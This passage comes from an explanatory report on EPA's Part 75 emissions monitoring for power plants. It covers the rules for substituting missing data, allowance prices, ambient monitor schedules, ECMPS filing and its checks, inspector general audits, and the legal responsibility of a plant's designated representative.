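In 2009 EPA's inspector general, whose office audits the agency, reported that EPA had no reasonable assurance that these gases were accurate. Schakenbach and his co-authors had already described crews from testing companies that did a test or its calculations incorrectly and told the plant only weeks later. If the plant had in fact failed the test, it had to replace its measured data with the rule's punitive substitute values, at its own expense. EPA set requirements for testers in a 2008 rule but later suspended them, according to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*, a list of changes to Part 75.

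EPA addressed both problems in a March 2011 rule that set up the Protocol Gas Verification Program to check the accuracy of calibration gases. Under the rule, if a plant tests its monitor with gas from a production site outside the program, the test generally can't validate any data unless an independent laboratory has analyzed the cylinder. A producer that stays out would therefore lose most of its power-plant customers, and EPA doesn't have to inspect every cylinder.

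The requirements for testers are less strict. Since March 2012, any company that conducts a RATA has had to certify that it follows ASTM D7036, an industry standard for competence. It can provide either a certificate from a national accreditation body or a letter signed by one of its own senior managers. At least one qualified person has to supervise the test on site. If the owner or an official observer finds out before the crew leaves that any part of the test lacked qualified supervision, that part does not count.

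A relative accuracy test audit (RATA) generally stays valid even if the testing company turns out not to meet the standard. This protects plants from losing data because of a contractor's paperwork, but it also means they have little to lose by hiring a mediocre crew, as long as the test follows the required procedure. EPA's main sanction under the rule is publicity. If a plant complains that a company gave it incomplete or inaccurate information about its competence, and EPA agrees, EPA may post the company's name on its website unless the company responds satisfactorily within 30 days. EPA recommends that people keep observing tests and reviewing the results whether or not the company conforms.

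### The temporary rule of 2020

The schedule assumes that crews can travel to the plant and get inside. When the COVID-19 pandemic made this difficult, plants risked missing deadlines and losing valid data as a result. A late RATA is normally allowed within 720 operating hours, or 30 days of continuous running, and the monitors must pass on the first attempt. Once that allowance ran out, a plant would have had to report substitute values, even if its monitors were working well.

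On April 22, 2020, EPA issued a temporary rule that allowed plants to keep reporting valid, measured data when travel limits, restricted access or other pandemic safety measures prevented a required test. Plants had to notify EPA, which published a list of the notifications. The option expired on October 19, 2020.

EPA accepted some risk in doing this, because a monitor that began to read low that summer could have gone longer than usual before a crew caught it. But a late test doesn't make a working monitor inaccurate, and for most of these plants the measured figure was probably much more accurate than a substitute value would have been.

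## What is reported when a monitor fails

The substitute values that plants with late tests avoided in 2020 originate in section 412(d) of the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, 2011), which covers any period in which a unit has no data from its monitors or from an approved alternative. The owner may offer EPA other information about emissions in that period. If that information doesn't satisfy the agency, EPA must "deem the unit to be operating in an uncontrolled manner" for the whole period and calculate its emissions on that basis. The owner is liable for any excess emissions that result, and paying for them does not protect the owner from other penalties for the same violation.

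Congress thus put the burden of proof on the owner. An uncontrolled unit runs without its pollution controls, which for a plant with a good scrubber could mean emissions twenty times higher than normal. Requiring a plant to report that level for every blocked sampling line would be very harsh. But Congress left the method of calculation to EPA, which wrote a graduated rule. A plant with a reliable monitor and a short gap in its data reports about what it was probably emitting. The longer the gap and the worse the monitor's record, the higher the figure the plant has to report.

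### Monitor data availability

The rule judges a monitor's record by its monitor data availability, the percentage of operating hours for which it produced valid data:

Availability = hours with valid data / hours the unit operated × 100

Both counts normally cover the last 8,760 hours in which the unit burned fuel, according to the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. That is the number of hours in a year, but a unit that runs 8,000 hours a year takes about 13 months to reach that total. Hours more than three years old don't count, so a unit that runs only 2,000 hours a year has a record of about 6,000 hours. The data system recalculates the percentage for every hour of a gap.

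Only operating hours count, so an owner can repair a monitor while the boiler is shut down without hurting the monitor's record. Hours on a certified backup monitor also count as valid.

With a full 8,760-hour record, each missing hour lowers availability by about 0.011 percentage points. A monitor can miss 438 hours, or about 18 days, before its availability drops below 95 percent. It drops below 90 percent after 876 missing hours and below 80 percent after 1,752, which is 73 days. A unit that runs 2,000 hours a year falls below 95 percent sooner, after 300 missing hours. Availability doesn't recover as soon as the monitor is repaired, because the missing hours stay in the calculation until enough new operating hours have replaced them.

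### The substitution ladder

The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out what a plant must report for each hour without a valid SO2 concentration.

| Monitor data availability | Length of gap | Concentration the plant reports |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
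| 90% to just under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 90% to just under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 80% to just under 90% | Any | Highest value in the previous 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The 90th percentile is the level that nine-tenths of the readings don't exceed. The 720 valid hours amount to 30 days of continuous running, and they include only measured data, so substitute values from an earlier gap can't affect them. The maximum potential concentration, the highest level the unit could plausibly emit, doesn't depend on recent readings at all. (A regulator could fill gaps in data on AI computing with a similar maximum.)

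The same four bands apply to missing flow readings, but the data system looks back over 2,160 valid hours and uses only those in which the unit's output was similar. For a short gap, it reports the average flow at that level of output. If availability is under 80 percent, the plant has to report the maximum potential flow, even if the unit was running at half load. When the concentration and flow monitors are both down, the system multiplies the two substitute values, so their errors compound.

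A new monitor has no record to judge, so for its first 720 valid hours the plant fills any gap, however long, with the average of the readings before and after it. If there are no earlier valid readings, the plant must report the maximum potential concentration.

### Units with scrubbers

Averaging the readings from before and after a gap would badly understate emissions if a scrubber failed during the gap and was working again by the end. The eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* therefore requires a plant with a scrubber to show, from the scrubber's own operating data, that it was working during each missing hour. The plant's designated representative, the named person who certifies its reports, must certify this evidence every quarter.

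If the plant can't show this, it must report the maximum potential concentration for the hour, even if the gap lasted only one hour and the monitor had a perfect record. The only alternative is to report a reading from a certified monitor at the scrubber's inlet, which measures the gas before the scrubber treats it. This rule comes closest to what Congress wrote, because the plant has to count the hour as uncontrolled unless it can prove otherwise.

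A plant that can prove its scrubber was working uses the usual tiers of substitute values, but with lower values for monitors with poor availability records. When availability is between 80 and 90 percent, the plant may report the highest level recorded with the controls running during the previous 720 valid hours. Below 80 percent, instead of the maximum potential concentration, it may report the greater of the highest level it would expect with working controls and 1.25 times the highest controlled reading.

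Missing scrubber records can greatly increase the emissions a unit has to report. Suppose a unit has the same gas flow as the imaginary coal unit, but with 2,000 ppm of SO2 entering a scrubber and 100 ppm leaving it. It emits 40 tons in 48 hours. If its monitor is down for those 48 hours and its scrubber records are also missing, it has to report 797 tons. With good scrubber records and an otherwise reliable monitor, it might report about 48 tons. NRG's explanation for the jump at Limestone is arithmetically possible, since about 33 days of undocumented gaps at a unit like this would add the 12,500 tons in dispute.

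### A 48-hour outage

The imaginary coal unit has no scrubber, so the ordinary ladder of substitute values applies. Suppose its SO2 monitor fails for 48 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The stack gas stays at its usual 400 ppm, so the unit actually emits 159 tons of SO2 in that time. Assume that over the previous 720 valid hours the 90th percentile was 480 ppm, the 95th percentile was 520 ppm and the highest value was 650 ppm, and that the maximum potential concentration is 2,000 ppm.

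If the monitor's availability is above 95 percent, the plant reports 480 ppm for every hour, because the gap is longer than 24 hours. The mass equation gives 7,968 pounds per hour, or 191 tons over the 48 hours. If the monitor's availability were lower, the plant would report higher emissions for the same breakdown.

| Monitor data availability | Reported concentration | Reported tons | Tons never emitted |
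|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 480 ppm | 191 | 32 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 520 ppm | 207 | 48 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 650 ppm | 259 | 100 |
| Under 80% | 2,000 ppm | 797 | 637 |

The outage lowers availability by only about half a percentage point, so the monitor's earlier record almost always determines the band. But a very long outage can take a monitor from the top band to the bottom by itself. If the hypothetical unit started with a perfect record and ran for 90 days without a working monitor, it would spend about 18 days in each of the top two bands, 37 in the next, and 17 in the bottom band, reporting the maximum potential concentration. It would report about 15,100 tons against true emissions of 7,200, and the last 17 days would account for more than two-thirds of the excess.

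### How the charge affects owners

Most owners will want to get a failed monitor working within a day. If a reliable monitor is out for 24 hours, the plant reports 80 tons, which is what it emitted. If the gap lasts one more hour, the plant must report all 25 hours at the 90th percentile, for a total of 100 tons when the unit emitted 83. Each further hour adds only about two-thirds of a ton to the excess. At a plant whose monitor availability has dropped below 80 percent, every missing hour adds about 13 tons to the excess from the start, so its owner has a strong reason to buy a backup monitor.

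The 24-hour limit also lets an owner report lower emissions by breaking up a long outage, because the rule counts each unbroken gap separately. One valid hour from a repaired or backup monitor in the middle of a two-day outage would leave two short gaps, and the owner would report about 159 tons instead of 191.

The rule deters short gaps least. If the imaginary unit burns dirtier coal for 20 hours, raising the concentration to 600 ppm, and the monitor is off for exactly those hours, the unit emits about 100 tons but reports 66. The owner keeps 33 allowances and can attribute the gap to maintenance. A unit that runs all year could have 18 day-long gaps and still have monitor availability above 95 percent. The rule for scrubbers prevents the most profitable version of this trick, switching off the monitor and the scrubber together, but a unit without a scrubber has no such check.

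Longer gaps can also let a plant report less than it emits, though only in unusual conditions. If the unit burned the 600 ppm coal throughout a 48-hour outage, and normal coal just before and after it, it would emit 239 tons and report 191. But if the dirtier coal was still burning when the monitor came back, the first reading after the gap would raise the before-and-after average, which the plant would have to report if it was higher than the percentile. Once monitor availability has dropped below 80 percent, a plant can hardly ever underreport this way, because the unit would have to emit more than its plausible maximum.

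Plants rarely have gaps in their monitoring data. EPA (2021) found that from 2015 through 2019, plants used substitute data for 0.9 percent of hourly SO2 concentrations and 1.1 percent of flow readings. The causes included breakdowns, routine maintenance, and missed or failed tests. For SO2, the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions made up at most 0.2 percent of hours, so most substitute data came from the milder rules. If the imaginary unit had gaps in these proportions, it would over-report its SO2 by roughly 1 percent at most.

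In July, EPA (2021) reported that the median SO2 monitor had finished 2020 with an availability of 99.8 percent, or about 18 missing hours out of 8,760. A median doesn't describe the worst monitors, and EPA left the outliers out of its charts. *Monitoring Insights*, EPA's list of such studies, had nothing newer on either subject as of its February 2025 update. Still, an industry that routinely hid high-emission days behind short gaps would need more missing hours than this. The imaginary unit could hide only about 30 tons out of 26,560 by burning 600 ppm coal in all 18 missing hours.

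### The price of an allowance

The owner must surrender allowances to cover substitute data, so the dollar cost of a gap depends on the allowance market. The clearing price at EPA's small annual auction, which is the lowest successful bid, gives a rough guide. The figures in the table come from EPA's *1999 SO2 Allowance Auction*, *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction*, *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction*, *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* and *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*. The last two columns show what the extra allowances for the imaginary unit's 48-hour outage would have cost with a good monitor record and with a very bad one.

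| Year | Clearing price | Extra cost, availability of 95% or more | Extra cost, availability under 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $200.55 | $6,400 | $128,000 |
| 2006 | $860.07 | $27,500 | $548,000 |
| 2011 | $2.00 | $64 | $1,300 |
| 2025 | $0.01 | $0.32 | $6.37 |
| 2026 | No bids | – | – |

In 1999, 23 bidders competed for about 150,000 allowances. In 2025, a single bidder bought all 125,000 allowances in the spot auction for $1,250. On March 31, 2026, EPA offered the same number and nobody bid. Emissions are now so far below the cap that plants have many more allowances than they need.

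The rule is still as strict in tons as it was in 1999, but allowances now cost almost nothing. If the owner of the imaginary unit left the SO2 monitor broken for a whole year and reported the maximum potential concentration for all 8,000 operating hours, the unit would report 132,800 tons, some 106,000 more than it emitted. The extra allowances would have cost about $21 million at the 1999 price but would cost about $1,060 at the 2025 price. Full monitoring costs $111,000 a year, so an owner concerned only with allowances would now save money by leaving the monitor broken.

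Owners have reasons besides the price of SO2 allowances to keep their monitors working. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to run a plant without meeting the monitoring requirements, whatever the plant reports for the missing hours. EPA also uses the data in several trading programs, so a missing NOx reading can cost money when a missing SO2 reading doesn't. Reasons like these must explain why the median SO2 monitor was still working 99.8 percent of the time in 2020, nine years after the auction price fell to $2. EPA's two analyses go back only to 2015, so they can't show whether owners took more care when a lost hour was expensive.

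Charging allowances for missing data has one advantage over a fixed fine. When the cap is tight and allowances are expensive, owners gain more by hiding emissions, but an unexplained gap also costs them proportionally more. The weakness is that the penalty disappears when allowances are worthless, even though regulators or researchers who use the data for purposes other than the cap still need good readings.

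### Honest breakdowns

Owners can reasonably object that the ladder charges them for emissions that never happened. A lightning strike or a faulty part can disable a monitor for two days without anyone at the plant doing anything wrong. After such an outage, the imaginary unit would need 32 extra allowances if its monitor had a good record and 637 if it had a bad one, even though the stack gas was the same in both cases. The substitute values also distort the public record, as the dispute over Limestone shows. However, EPA labels each hourly value with a code for how the plant obtained it, so a careful researcher can exclude the substitutes.

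The argument for the charge is that only the operator can keep the monitor running. The plant decides how many spare parts to stock, whether to pay for a backup, and how quickly to call a technician. EPA can't do any of this, and it usually can't tell an honest breakdown from a staged one. If an honest explanation were enough to avoid the charge, every owner would claim to have one, and EPA would have to investigate thousands of gaps. In practice, the agency spends almost no time on individual cases. Of the 1.1 million hourly values that plants substituted from 2015 through 2019, EPA put only 294 in the category it reviews case by case.

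The rule for substitute data accounts better for how long a gap lasts than for why it started. It makes some allowance for the cause, since a reliable monitor's first day of failure brings no extra charge and a backup monitor avoids the charge completely. A plant with a poor record is charged from the first hour, but its owner has usually had months of warning.

The rule also lets owners of scrubbers ask EPA to approve a procedure for calculating the missing concentrations from the scrubber's operating data, which should be more accurate than a percentile. They may use this procedure only while the monitor's availability is at least 90 percent, so they have to keep the monitor in good order to qualify.

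### Monitors with no charge for gaps

EPA also uses a network of outdoor air monitors, run by state and local agencies, to decide whether an area meets national air-quality standards. Nobody has to surrender extra allowances when data from these monitors are missing. An area that fails the standards may have to impose costly controls on its industry, so both the agencies and local polluters can gain from a record of clean air.

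Many fine-particle monitors don't run every day. A technician has to collect a filter for each sample, so EPA lets agencies sample on one day in three, six or twelve. In 2023, 193 of 956 sites still sampled this way. EPA had published the schedule on its website every year since at least 2001, so anyone could look up the days when these sites would not be sampling.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined whether the air was dirtier on days when monitors were off. Its staff used daily estimates of particle pollution, from a model that combines satellite data, weather and monitor readings, to compare the days when each of 1,187 sites was running with the days when it wasn't. From 2014 through 2020, pollution near sites that sampled one day in three was about 9 percent higher on the off days. Near sites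 meant to run daily, it was about 4 percent higher on days they were off.

The inspector general's staff then tested 877 sites individually. They found significantly worse air on the off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36 percent), but at only 22 of 609 daily sites (4 percent). Some sites changed schedule and appear in both groups. Counting the hidden pollution would have moved 18 percent of the sites with worse off days from meeting the standard to failing it.

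These results don't prove cheating. The inspector general found no sign of malicious behavior at any specific site, and some sites had cleaner air when their monitors were off. The model also relies partly on monitor readings, so its estimates could be less accurate on days without one, which might account for some of the difference.

An earlier study, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021), gives better evidence that people were responding to the schedule. It used satellite data to show that air near monitors on a one-day-in-six schedule was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. The inspector general's report puts the average difference at 1.6 percent, rising to more than 7 percent in counties close to the legal limit. The difference was almost zero in counties with clean air, and it disappeared when an agency permanently closed a monitor. Weather is very unlikely to produce that pattern.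 Zou also found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped organize the reductions.

The two studies don't fully agree. Among sites that sampled one day in three, Zou found an effect only at those far from a daily monitor. The inspector general found a large effect at sites on the one-in-three schedule and got no clear result for those that sampled one day in six. The evidence that gaps in this network hide pollution is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

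Zou's study concerns polluters who adjust to a schedule, but an agency can also switch off its own monitor when it expects bad air, much as a power plant might on a dirty day. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors tended to be off on days with an air-quality alert. Local governments base these alerts on their own forecasts, so the alerts show what officials expected before the monitor went off. A Jersey City monitor, suspected of having been shut down deliberately during the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam, took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the researchers found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas.

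EPA's air-quality office had found a similar pattern in its own data. In a preliminary 2022 analysis, 79 of 1,343 particle monitors and 36 of 1,536 ozone monitors were off more often on high-pollution days than on other days. A regulator could therefore concentrate on a fairly short list of monitors.

The comparison with power plants is imperfect because the polluter owns the smokestack monitor and the rule schedules no days without monitoring. But a short gap at a reliable plant resembles an unsampled day in that the missing time is assumed to be like the measured time around it. Researchers could apply the method of Mu and colleagues to smokestacks by checking whether short gaps tend to fall in hours when other records, such as coal deliveries, point to high emissions.

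EPA has tried to fix the outdoor network by not publishing the 2025 monitoring schedule and agreeing not to publish later ones, an official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network (*Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, 2026). This makes it harder for a factory to time its emissions, but it doesn't stop an agency from switching off its own monitor. To address that, the inspector general recommended regular checks against satellite and modeled data, and EPA agreed. Replacing the filters with continuous monitors would remove the scheduled gaps and save money, since a continuous monitor costs about $22,000 a year and a filter-based one about $41,000.

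## How the data reach the regulator and are checked

A power plant measures its emissions every hour but reports them to EPA quarterly, so EPA staff have no live feed. The plant's data system stores the hourly values until the quarter ends, and the plant then has 30 days to file them electronically. The window for the third quarter of 2025 closed on October 30, according to the ECMPS blog, a support site for the filing software. A reading from July 1 could therefore have reached EPA nearly four months after it was taken.

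The delay matters little in a program that counts allowances once a year. Some hourly values aren't even final when the hour ends, because a plant can't fill a short gap in its data until it has a valid reading from the hour after the gap. EPA checks the data every quarter so that owners can correct problems before the annual count and often avoid large penalties, according to Schakenbach and colleagues. Schreifels reports that EPA also runs a trial count and warns owners who would have too few allowances.

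### The three files

Plants file their data through EPA's Emissions Collection and Monitoring Plan System (ECMPS). The *ECMPS Beta User Guide*, EPA's manual for a test site that works like the real one, describes what goes into the system.

The first is the monitoring plan, which the owner drew up before certification. Besides the analyzers and formulas, it records which boilers feed which stack, how the plant measures each pollutant and the span of each analyzer. A second file contains the results of linearity checks, RATAs and other periodic tests, along with events that affect a monitor's certification. The third contains the daily calibrations and the hourly record, which includes emissions, heat input and the unit's output. The imaginary coal unit, running 8,000 hours a year, would file about 2,000 hourly records a quarter. (ECMPS also takes files for a separate rule on mercury and other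 toxic emissions.)

Staff can type the monitoring plan and the test results directly into ECMPS, but hourly emissions must be uploaded as a file from another program, normally the plant's data system. Uploading a file prevents typing errors in thousands of figures, but someone can still edit the file beforehand. EPA's guide recommends a type of text editor for doing this, since plants sometimes have honest corrections to make.

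### From the plant to the public record

A staff member first "checks out" the plant's record, which stops colleagues from editing it at the same time. ECMPS checks the format of each file on arrival. It then evaluates the monitoring plan, the tests and the emissions, in that order, because the emissions data depend on the tests and the test results depend on the span in the monitoring plan.

The plant then gets a report listing any problems. Critical errors block the filing until the plant corrects them or someone suppresses them, which presumably requires EPA's agreement. The designated representative or an authorized agent then certifies the data and files everything together. The representative's signature makes the figures legally binding.

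The filed data become EPA's official record, and anyone can read them on the ECMPS site without an account. Users can also search and download emissions data from a separate public database, Clean Air Markets Program Data. A journalist or neighbor can look up what a single unit emitted in a given hour, and a rival owner can check whether another plant's figures are plausible.

An owner who finds a mistake after the window has closed must ask EPA to reopen the quarter and give a reason on its *Request Data Resubmission Form*. Plants can submit tests they have not filed before at any time, without a request. Owners can also edit the monitoring plan at any time, which later caused a small problem.

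### From optional checks to ECMPS 2.0

In the program's first decade, plants filed in a standard format called electronic data reporting. EPA also gave them optional software for checking their reports before filing. Schakenbach and his co-authors encouraged its use in 2006 because it reduced the number of reports plants had to resubmit. ECMPS later made the checks a required part of filing. Its first version was a desktop program that accepted files in XML, a common format for structured data.

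The current version, ECMPS 2.0, runs in a web browser and accepts data in JSON, a newer format. EPA released the first part in December 2021. In a 2020 rule on mercury reporting, EPA assumed that the whole system would be working by the start of 2024, but development took about two years longer (*Frequent Questions about the Re-engineering Effort*). EPA shut down the desktop version on February 13, 2026 (*Reporting Data using ECMPS*), and had finished deploying the new one by April (*Re-engineering Effort*). The changeover fell between two filing deadlines, so plants could still report on time.

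The new version cannot create emissions files for low emitters, so owners who chose the simplest monitoring method to avoid such work have to produce the files another way.

The Clean Air Markets Division ran the system for most of the program's history, and the Industrial Processing and Power Division runs it now. EPA reorganized its air office in the fall of 2025. *EPA launches air office revamp amid deregulatory push* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2025) reported that the reorganization plan would replace two of the office's four major branches.

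### What automated checks can establish

ECMPS applies thousands of checks to each filing. EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022) gives examples of the problems they detect, including mathematical errors, missing test results, and data from an alternative method at a unit that is supposed to have a CEMS. If the imaginary unit reported 400 ppm, 100 million cubic feet, and 6,500 pounds of SO2 for an hour, the software would flag the mass as an error, because the equation gives 6,640 pounds. It would also flag a RATA that the plant recorded as a pass when the results of its nine runs showed a failure.

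These checks compare the plant's figures with the rule, the monitoring plan and each other, but they can't establish whether the probe sampled the real stack gas. If air leaked into the imaginary unit's sampling line and made up 5 percent of the sample, the analyzer would read 380 ppm instead of 400, and the data system would correctly calculate 6,308 pounds from that reading. The monitor could still pass its daily test, which allows an error of 50 ppm. The unit could pass every check in ECMPS while under-reporting by about 1,300 tons a year.

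Invented figures can also pass the checks if they are arithmetically consistent. So can readings from instruments that staff have tampered with, as happened at the Berkshire power plant in Massachusetts.

EPA publishes the specifications for its checks, and plants run the checks before filing. Honest owners can therefore fix a mistake in minutes instead of hearing about it weeks later. But a dishonest owner can also use the checks to test false data before filing it, so EPA does not disclose some of its other tools, according to Schakenbach and his co-authors.

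### Statistical screening

After each quarter's filing, EPA staff search the data for values that are allowed but unlikely, such as a concentration that stays exactly the same for days. When they find one, they contact the plant, which refiles if necessary. They also compare some of the data with what plants report to the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency. This comparison may catch a plant that under-reports to EPA but doesn't change its other reports to match.

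EPA uses one test to look for leaks like the one in the example. Ordinary air contains almost no CO2, so a leak that lowers the SO2 reading by 5 percent also lowers the CO2 reading, from 12 percent to about 11.4, if both analyzers share the sampling line. SO2 varies with the sulfur in the coal, which can hide such a change, but CO2 from a steadily run boiler varies much less. EPA plots the daily average CO2 reading on a control chart, a graph with upper and lower limits based on the normal range, and looks for stretches outside the limits. Schreifels's example charts more than a year of readings from one monitor. EPA describes the method as a way to detect under-reported emissions.

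An unusual stretch of data is only a reason to call the plant, because CO2 readings also fall when a boiler takes in more air than before. The method would also miss a fault in the SO2 analyzer alone or a wrong factor in the SO2 formula.

Another tool produces a list of candidates for field audits, on-site inspections of the monitors and their records. Schakenbach and his co-authors mention a weak relationship between the fuel energy a unit burns and the electricity it generates as one warning sign. By 2018, the Targeting Tool for Field Audits used eight factors related to data quality. Analysts make the final choice after also considering how much a plant emits, what fuel it burns (coal plants get priority), when it is due to retire, and whether a state or an EPA regional office has an interest in it.

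### The inspector general's audit of the data

The best outside test of this system is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019). The auditors randomly selected 85 of the 725 units that used CEMS for both SO2 and NOx under EPA's trading programs, dropped eight that had stopped operating, and examined the other 77. They collected each unit's test data from January 2016 through March 2018 and recalculated the result of every daily calibration, linearity check and RATA on its SO2 and NOx monitors.

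| Test | Results recalculated | Reported as failed or aborted | Pass or fail not supported by the data | Wrong type of pass recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily calibration | 231,132 | 2,353 | 0 | 5,720 |
| Linearity check | 2,231 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| RATA | 887 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Every reported pass or fail matched the underlying figures. The calibration gases were in the required ranges, and plants did nearly all the linearity checks and relative accuracy test audits (RATAs) on time. When a test was late, the plant followed the rules for reporting it.

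The auditors found two kinds of mistakes. The more common one was recording the wrong limit for a test. Each test has a standard limit and an alternative one, such as the 15 ppm limit for a RATA on a very clean stack, and plants are supposed to record which one the monitor met. About 2.4 percent of the results were wrong, nearly always because the plant recorded the standard limit when the monitor had met only the alternative. The monitor had still passed, so the emissions data remained valid. EPA added a check for this mistake in March 2019.

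The other mistake affected eight calibrations at three plants, but it revealed a gap in the software. The plants had filed their data and then changed the span in the monitoring plan for a period that the data covered. ECMPS had already accepted the calibrations and didn't evaluate them again, so the record contained calibration errors calculated from a span that no longer applied. An owner could in principle file a quarter's data, pass every check, and then change the assumptions behind the results. The auditors found no sign that anyone had done this on purpose, and all three plants filed corrected data.

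The result is strong evidence for the electronic checks, but a random sample of this size can miss a rare problem. If 27 of the 725 units had filed an unsupported result, the sample would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The auditors also left out the three tests that apply only to flow monitors, which matter just as much to the reported tons.

A more basic limit is that the auditors recalculated the tests from figures the plants had supplied, so if a technician had written down a calibration that never took place, the recalculation would have confirmed it. The plants did report 2,353 failed or aborted calibrations, roughly one per unit per month, which is mildly reassuring about their honesty.

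### Field audits

Only someone at the plant can compare the record with the equipment. In a field audit, inspectors examine the monitors, watch a calibration, read the maintenance logs and interview the staff. Some also test the monitors with their own instruments. They also read the plant's quality assurance plan, which owners must write but don't have to file electronically. One simple check is to compare the number stamped on each gas cylinder with its certificate and with the entry in the data system, because a wrong entry does the same harm as a mislabeled cylinder.

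The inspector general found that EPA or its contractor audited only 16 of the more than 1,000 facilities in the programs on site from the start of 2016 to the end of June 2018. At that pace, visiting every plant would take more than 160 years. EPA spent about $60,000 a year on the audits in 2016 and 2017 and $69,000 in 2018, when it planned six.

EPA expected the states to do much of the field auditing, but the rule doesn't require them to. Nine of the ten state agencies the auditors contacted did no field audits under Part 75. The tenth, Michigan, said it did them but had not done any recently. However, seven of the states did some of the same checks during other inspections, and New Hampshire did equivalent work every year at all six of its plants.

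States' grant agreements with EPA once committed them to auditing 10 percent of the covered facilities, but this commitment disappeared at some point between 2004 and 2010. At the 2018 cost, auditing that many plants would take a little over $1 million, a tiny part of the program's annual cost.

The 16 audits produced 50 recommendations, and EPA could have spotted almost none of the problems from the filed data. Most of the recommendations concerned outdated plans, missing entries in maintenance logs and the use of substitute data. The problems look more like sloppy record-keeping than hidden emissions, although a mistake with substitute data can change the reported tons. Sixteen plants are too few to generalize from, particularly as EPA chose them for their size and risk.

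It is debatable how much the shortage of field audits matters. A RATA already puts an independent instrument in the stack once or twice a year, and the test crew learns more about the gas than an inspector who only reads logs. But the owner hires the crew and knows when it is coming. The test also reveals little about the rest of the year, while maintenance logs cover all of it. The inspector general concluded that without visits EPA lacks adequate confirmation that the monitors are producing accurate data. That seems right, and more field audits would cost little.

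### What changed after 2019

EPA accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations. One was to write a shorter audit procedure for state inspectors to use when they were at a plant for another reason. On its page of *Virtual and Field Audit Resources*, EPA dates its abbreviated guide July 15, 2019, less than three weeks after the audit came out. The version EPA (2020) posted covers the gas cylinders, their certificates and the RATAs.

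The other recommendation was to make ECMPS re-evaluate old data whenever an owner changes the monitoring plan they depend on. EPA started looking for such changes by other means in March 2019 and promised the automated check by March 31, 2025. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) still listed the work as unfinished on May 31, 2025, though the shorter audit procedure was no longer on the list. ECMPS 2.0 may have solved the problem, but its user guide describes a new evaluation only for the edited plan and doesn't mention the accepted data that depend on it.

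EPA's audit page gives no totals, so it is unclear whether field audits have become more or less frequent since 2018. Indirect evidence suggests a decline. In 2019, the head of the branch responsible for monitoring expected funding for field audits to fall that year and afterwards, and the pandemic then made visits harder.

EPA has since added desk audits, which it conducts by email and video call over 12 to 16 weeks. It chooses plants at random or because of problems in their data. The auditor asks for 13 kinds of document and up to 15 photographs, including the number engraved on each gas cylinder and a screenshot of the matching entry in the data system. The standard questions cover some things that ECMPS can't detect, such as whether staff have moved the probe or whether the software applies any scaling factor to the readings before reporting them.

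Desk audits need no travel, so EPA can probably do more of them for the same money. They can also reveal a wrong cylinder number or a forgotten scaling factor. But the plant's staff take the photographs after EPA has told them what to photograph, and the auditor has to rely on their answers about the probe.

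## How the reported number gains legal force

EPA has no instruments of its own in the smokestacks and visits few plants, so it almost never has a second figure to compare with the one a plant reports. Under the Acid Rain Program it seldom needs one, because the law treats the plant's own record as the measure of what the plant emitted. If an owner's allowances don't cover the recorded emissions, the owner owes a penalty without EPA having to sue.

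### The duty to measure

Section 412 of the Clean Air Act requires owners to install monitors, forbids them to run a plant without meeting the monitoring rules, and governs missing data. EPA spelled out the ban in Part 75. The eCFR's *Subpart A—General* prohibits owners from letting a unit emit SO2, NOx or CO2 without accounting for all of it by the rule's methods, and from disrupting a monitor to avoid recording emissions. An owner may permanently take a monitor out of use only if the unit has retired, another approved method has taken over, or a replacement is about to be tested.

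These prohibitions matter most now that allowances cost almost nothing. An owner who saved $111,000 by leaving the imaginary coal unit's monitor broken for a year would break the law on each of its roughly 333 operating days. According to Schakenbach and colleagues, the maximum civil penalty in 2006 was $32,500 per violation per day. It has since risen with inflation. Even at the 2006 rate, the owner would risk $10.8 million in penalties, and a fine of 1 percent of that would cancel nearly all the saving.

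Each plant must also hold an Acid Rain permit, which the eCFR defines as a "legally binding written document" setting out the requirements for that plant, its owners and its designated representative. The eCFR's *Standard requirements*, which apply to all plants, make operating in line with the permit a duty in itself. The permit thus turns general regulations into the obligations of one named plant. Changing the permit later does not excuse an earlier violation.

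### One signature for all the owners

A large power plant may have several owners and a separate company that runs it. If each could blame the others for a bad report, EPA would have to work out who was responsible before it could hold anyone to the figures. The eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative* avoids this by requiring each plant to have exactly one representative, whose filings, actions and failures to act legally bind every owner and operator, regardless of any private agreements among the owners.

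J. J. Keller's *Designated Representative* (2025) reprints the surrounding provisions, which cover most of the ways an owner or representative might try to avoid responsibility for a filing. An owner is bound even if the plant left that owner off its list. A new representative is bound by everything the previous one filed. EPA won't settle private disputes over the representative's authority, and it can keep processing filings while a dispute continues. EPA will not issue the plant a permit or record any transfer of allowances for it until the agency has a complete certificate naming the representative. An alternate may act in the representative's place, and either of them may let an agent file electronically, but the agent's filing counts as their own.

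The representative must sign a fixed statement with every submission. The signer certifies "under penalty of law" that they have personally examined the information and, after asking the people responsible for obtaining it, believe it to be true, accurate and complete. The signer also acknowledges that false statements can lead to a fine or imprisonment. EPA may not act on a submission without the signed statement.

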